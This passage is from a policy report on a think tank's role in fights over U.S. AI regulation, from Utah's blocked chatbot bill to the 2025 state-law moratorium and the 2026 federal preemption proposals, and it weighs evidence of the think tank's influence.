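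A House committee unanimously approved HB 286 (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). On February 12, the White House sent Cullimore, by then the Senate majority leader, a memo calling the bill "unfixable". A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that White House officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. The House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026).

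The White House's intervention is the best-documented cause, but state leaders also gave their own reasons. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that legislators needed more time. Cullimore said it would shape the technology itself, whereas Utah's approach was to regulate particular uses. The Institute makes much the same argument, but Cullimore didn't need it to persuade him. He had raised this concern in January, before the White House memo, and had followed the same approach in SB 149, before the Institute was active.

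The memo is one sentence long and mentions no outside group. Emails between the Institute and legislative leaders, which someone could request under Utah's public records law, might reveal a role that hasn't been publicly documented. Any such influence seems to have had limits, since legislative leaders backed Fiefia's chatbot bill although Frazier had criticized it as well. By early March, that bill had passed the House and a Senate committee.

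## The push for federal preemption

In Washington, the Institute's staff have argued for federal preemption in a formal comment, testimony and coalition letters. Their fullest list of requests is in the comment Chilson and Smith filed on March 14, 2025, on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. About two months later, a House committee took up a moratorium on state AI laws.

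### What the Institute asked for

Chilson and Smith put state laws at the top of their list. They wanted President Trump to sign an "Anti-Patchwork Executive Order" declaring that the country should have one light-touch set of AI rules, based on how people use AI. The order would also:

- have agencies say when a state's AI laws would disqualify it from federal programs, including those for broadband and chip manufacturing
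- speed up permits for projects in states with AI-friendly rules
- exempt federal contractors from state AI rules that would hinder their work
- have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comment to state legislatures on how AI bills would affect competition.

The FTC's comments would not bind a legislature, but opponents of a bill could then cite a federal agency instead of a think tank.

Chilson and Smith also wanted the administration to press Congress for a law that preempted restrictive state rules or banned certain kinds of state AI law. They gave three examples. A "negative liability" law would limit the liability of developers of general-purpose models when someone else uses a model to cause damage. A safe harbor law would exempt developers from other state and federal rules if they followed a set of light-touch practices. The third example was a federal right to compute, for which they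 cited Montana's bill.

They asked the attorney general to prepare to support private lawsuits against state AI laws under the dormant commerce clause. This doctrine bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Such cases are hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules for pork, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

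The remaining AI requests concerned the federal government itself. Chilson and Smith wanted the White House to review every proposed federal AI rule, and agencies to release more of their text, images and audio for training models. They proposed a federal version of Utah's learning laboratory. They also wanted to rename the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Standards Institute and keep it out of controversial policy decisions. They wanted the Justice Department to argue in AI lawsuits that the companies that deploy a model should be held responsible instead of its developer.

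In the energy half of the comment, Chilson and Smith asked for shorter environmental reviews and new radiation standards for nuclear plants. They also urged the administration to settle a lawsuit in which Utah, Texas and the reactor company Last Energy are trying to free small reactors from federal licensing. Authority over those reactors, they wrote, "properly belongs to the states". They favored state control of small reactors but federal control of AI, and both positions would probably mean lighter regulation.

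### The argument for one national rule

The case for preemption starts from the claim that AI development is interstate commerce. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) says that a model trained in one state "is deployed in all of them". The strictest state could then set the rules for the whole country, although most Americans have no vote there. This is a good reason for Congress to take an interest in how companies develop models, but a weaker reason to override state laws on automated decisions. When a Denver employer uses software to rank Denver applicants, the effects are mostly local, wherever the developer trained the model.

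Supporters also argue that differing state laws raise costs. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter that Chilson signed, warned that companies would pass those costs on to consumers but did not estimate them. Most state AI bills have not become law, so companies do not have to comply with them, though they may have to plan for bills that could pass.

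Small firms supposedly suffer most, because they have less money for lawyers and compliance staff. *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson's (2025) testimony to Congress, cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that established companies often use regulation to keep competitors out. That is a real concern with automated decision laws, which can apply to small companies, but it matters less for state AI safety laws, since few developers of the most capable models are small. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent some of the largest technology companies, also signed the coalition letter. Those companies would have less reason to oppose conflicting state laws if the laws mainly protected them from competition.

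Supporters conclude from these premises that Congress should set one rule, but the main difficulty is that Congress has not done so. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes a newspaper article in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". The signers of the coalition letter replied that temporary preemption would give Congress time to write a national framework, while existing laws continued to apply. But temporary preemption could also make Congress less likely to act, because companies already relieved of state rules would have less reason to press for a federal one.

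States have also moved faster than Congress, a point that EFF, a digital rights group, made against the moratorium. Neil Richards, a law professor, told a House hearing that AI was sure to cause harm but that nobody could be sure how, according to StateScoop. He called it reckless to stop states from adapting. But moving quickly also has drawbacks. Chilson and Smith pointed to Colorado, which they said had passed an AI law that "no one knows how to implement".

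Critics also say that preemption would give AI companies immunity, and some compare it to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Chilson called this "exactly backward" because the White House's 2026 proposal would leave general tort law in place and block only new duties and new grounds for lawsuits. That is a fair defense of the proposal, but it doesn't fit his own 2025 request for a negative liability law. That law would have limited developers' liability for harm that other people caused with their models, much as Section 230 does for websites.

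### Testimony in Congress

Chilson has testified to Congress several times and is the only Institute staff member with documented testimony there. He spoke at a Senate hearing on AI and elections in September 2023, before the Institute's public launch, and criticized President Biden's executive order on AI at a House hearing in March 2024. In the spring of 2025 he appeared before two House subcommittees on consecutive days.

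The hearing on April 1 was mainly about data centers and electricity. Chilson said that legislators had introduced over 900 state AI bills since January (House Oversight Committee, *America's AI Moonshot*, transcript, 2025). He asked Congress to protect developers from conflicting state rules. The subcommittee's chairman, Eric Burlison, asked what was holding the country back. Chilson named slow energy permits and state laws that regulate software in general instead of particular uses, such as medical devices. He said Congress "needs to step in on" the state laws.

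The next day's hearing was about competition, and preemption was the first of six recommendations in Chilson's written testimony. Representative Mark Harris, a North Carolina Republican, asked him to summarize the Institute's requests for the Action Plan. Chilson said the top request was to stop the "flowing tide" of state AI regulation, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said states were trying to make companies ensure that a model could never be used to hurt anyone. His claim repeated the exaggeration in the 2024 coalition letter against SB 1047.

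Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, asked how Congress could protect American AI companies. Chilson said they did not need protection, but he called poorly developed state regulation one of the biggest threats. When Hageman then asked whether preemption was important, Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, said it was "very important".

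Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, told the hearing about a call center worker on the Gulf Coast whose employer docked her pay because AI software had made errors in transcribing her calls. Bedoya blamed the software's trouble with local accents and called for limits on automated management. Chilson prefers to regulate uses of AI, and managing workers with it is one such use. A federal law that blocked state rules on such software without replacing them would leave workers like her with fewer protections.

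Chilson returned to the House on June 30, 2026, for a hearing on economic competitiveness and supply chains. The endnotes to his written statement, Chilson (2026), cite European technology rules and draft bills on open-source AI, robotics and quantum computing, but not the main preemption bill, which two House members had published that month.

### The 2025 moratorium

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill in May 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on June 5, let the commerce secretary deny states that regulated AI models a share of $500 million in new funding under a federal broadband program. Chilson and Smith had named that program in March as one that states with restrictive AI laws might lose access to, but nothing shows that the senators took the idea from them.

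Larger organizations campaigned for the moratorium. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) endorsed it in a letter to the House speaker, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) signed a letter with state and local chambers and other trade groups. The moratorium resembled a "learning period" that the R Street Institute had proposed in 2024, according to the institute's *In dramatic reversal, Senate kills AI-law moratorium*.

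The Institute's documented role was mostly commentary. In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt general laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's voice, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. LawAI warned that this phrase would lead to lawsuits and that the exemption could fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Chilson disagreed, saying that the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. They may both have been right, because the exemption improved on the earlier text, but a company could still have argued that a law against AI voice cloning burdened AI disproportionately.

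Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A few Republicans had objected that the moratorium would allow more deepfakes, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The margin overstates the opposition, since some senators who had supported the moratorium must have voted to remove it once the deal collapsed. Chilson called the result disappointing but not surprising and said that Congress still had to establish a federal framework, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

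### The Action Plan and the executive order

Three weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposed the plan, said in a press release, *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025), that it could cut off federal funds to states because of their "AI regulatory climate". This closely matches Chilson and Smith's request on federal funding. Determining how many of their other requests the plan adopted would require comparing them with its full text.

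President Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) explains that the president cannot override state laws by order. The order instead let the attorney general sue states or withhold funds from them, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025). It also told White House officials to draft recommendations for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

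### The 2026 proposals

The White House sent those recommendations to Congress in March 2026 as a four-page framework. It covered seven areas, including child protection, free speech and the preemption of some state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. By then, supporters of preemption had largely accepted one of their critics' main points, that Congress should not preempt state laws without setting a national framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus on this point.

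Chilson signed two coalition letters in this period. In the January letter, organized by Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group in Charles Koch's network, more than 40 signers asked for temporary preemption. In the March letter, published by Independent Women (2026), 32 signers endorsed the White House framework. Chilson's name is second on both, but the lists are largely alphabetical by organization, so its position is weak evidence of his role. Two weeks after the March letter, Chilson cited it in his article as evidence of broad support for the framework, without mentioning that he had signed it.

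On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

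Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The Institute has no documented position on the draft, which would give it only part of what it has asked for. The draft would stop states from regulating model development, as the Institute wants. But it would leave states free to regulate uses of AI, so automated decision laws like Colorado's could largely survive. It would also put safety duties on developers nationwide, similar to those Barkley criticized in California's law.

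Opponents wanted Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the draft and set "a strong federal floor" instead, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter* (2026). A floor would answer the objection that preemption weakens protection, because states could still adopt stricter rules, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

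No federal preemption law was in place by November 2026, when voters elected a new Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wrote that its members had shown an appetite for heavier AI regulation, but that the president, who wants light regulation, could veto any bill. That could make preemption harder to pass, because a bill strict enough for Congress might be too strict for the president.

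### Evidence of influence on federal policy

Several federal actions resemble the requests on state laws that Chilson and Smith made in March 2025.

| Request in March 2025 | Closest documented federal action | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Declare support for one light-touch national regime | December 2025 executive order | Close match |
| Deny some federal money to states with restrictive AI laws | July 2025 Action Plan; December order | Close match |
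| Support private lawsuits against state AI laws | December order | The order goes further, letting the attorney general sue |
| Propose a federal law preempting restrictive state rules | March 2026 White House framework | Close match, but Congress has not passed such a law |
| Have the FTC comment to state legislatures | None | No documented match |
| Speed up permits in AI-friendly states | None | No documented match |
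| Exempt federal contractors from some state AI rules | None | No documented match |

Others wanted similar policies, so these matches do not show that the Institute influenced the administration. In February 2025, Andreessen Horowitz had published a paper on the roles of Congress and the states. Chilson and Smith cited it to support their warning about conflicting state laws, so the venture capital firm may have influenced the Institute. Demand Progress said that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan reportedly devised the Action Plan, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The letter from Americans for Prosperity came too late to have shaped the plan or the December order, but it may also have influenced the March 2026 framework.

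The best evidence that officials noticed the Institute comes from the House. Harris asked about its comment, and a House Oversight Committee press release quoted Chilson saying Congress needed to "build the right launchpad" for AI. But Republicans ran both committees, and some of them already agreed with Chilson. Before any witness spoke at the April 2 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Scott Fitzgerald, warned that early regulation "locks in incumbents."

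There is no documented case of Institute staff moving into the federal government or meeting with the officials who wrote the Action Plan or the executive order. The comment allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so the lack of credit does not rule out influence. Emails, calendars and drafts from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would be the best place to look. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover the president's closest advisers.
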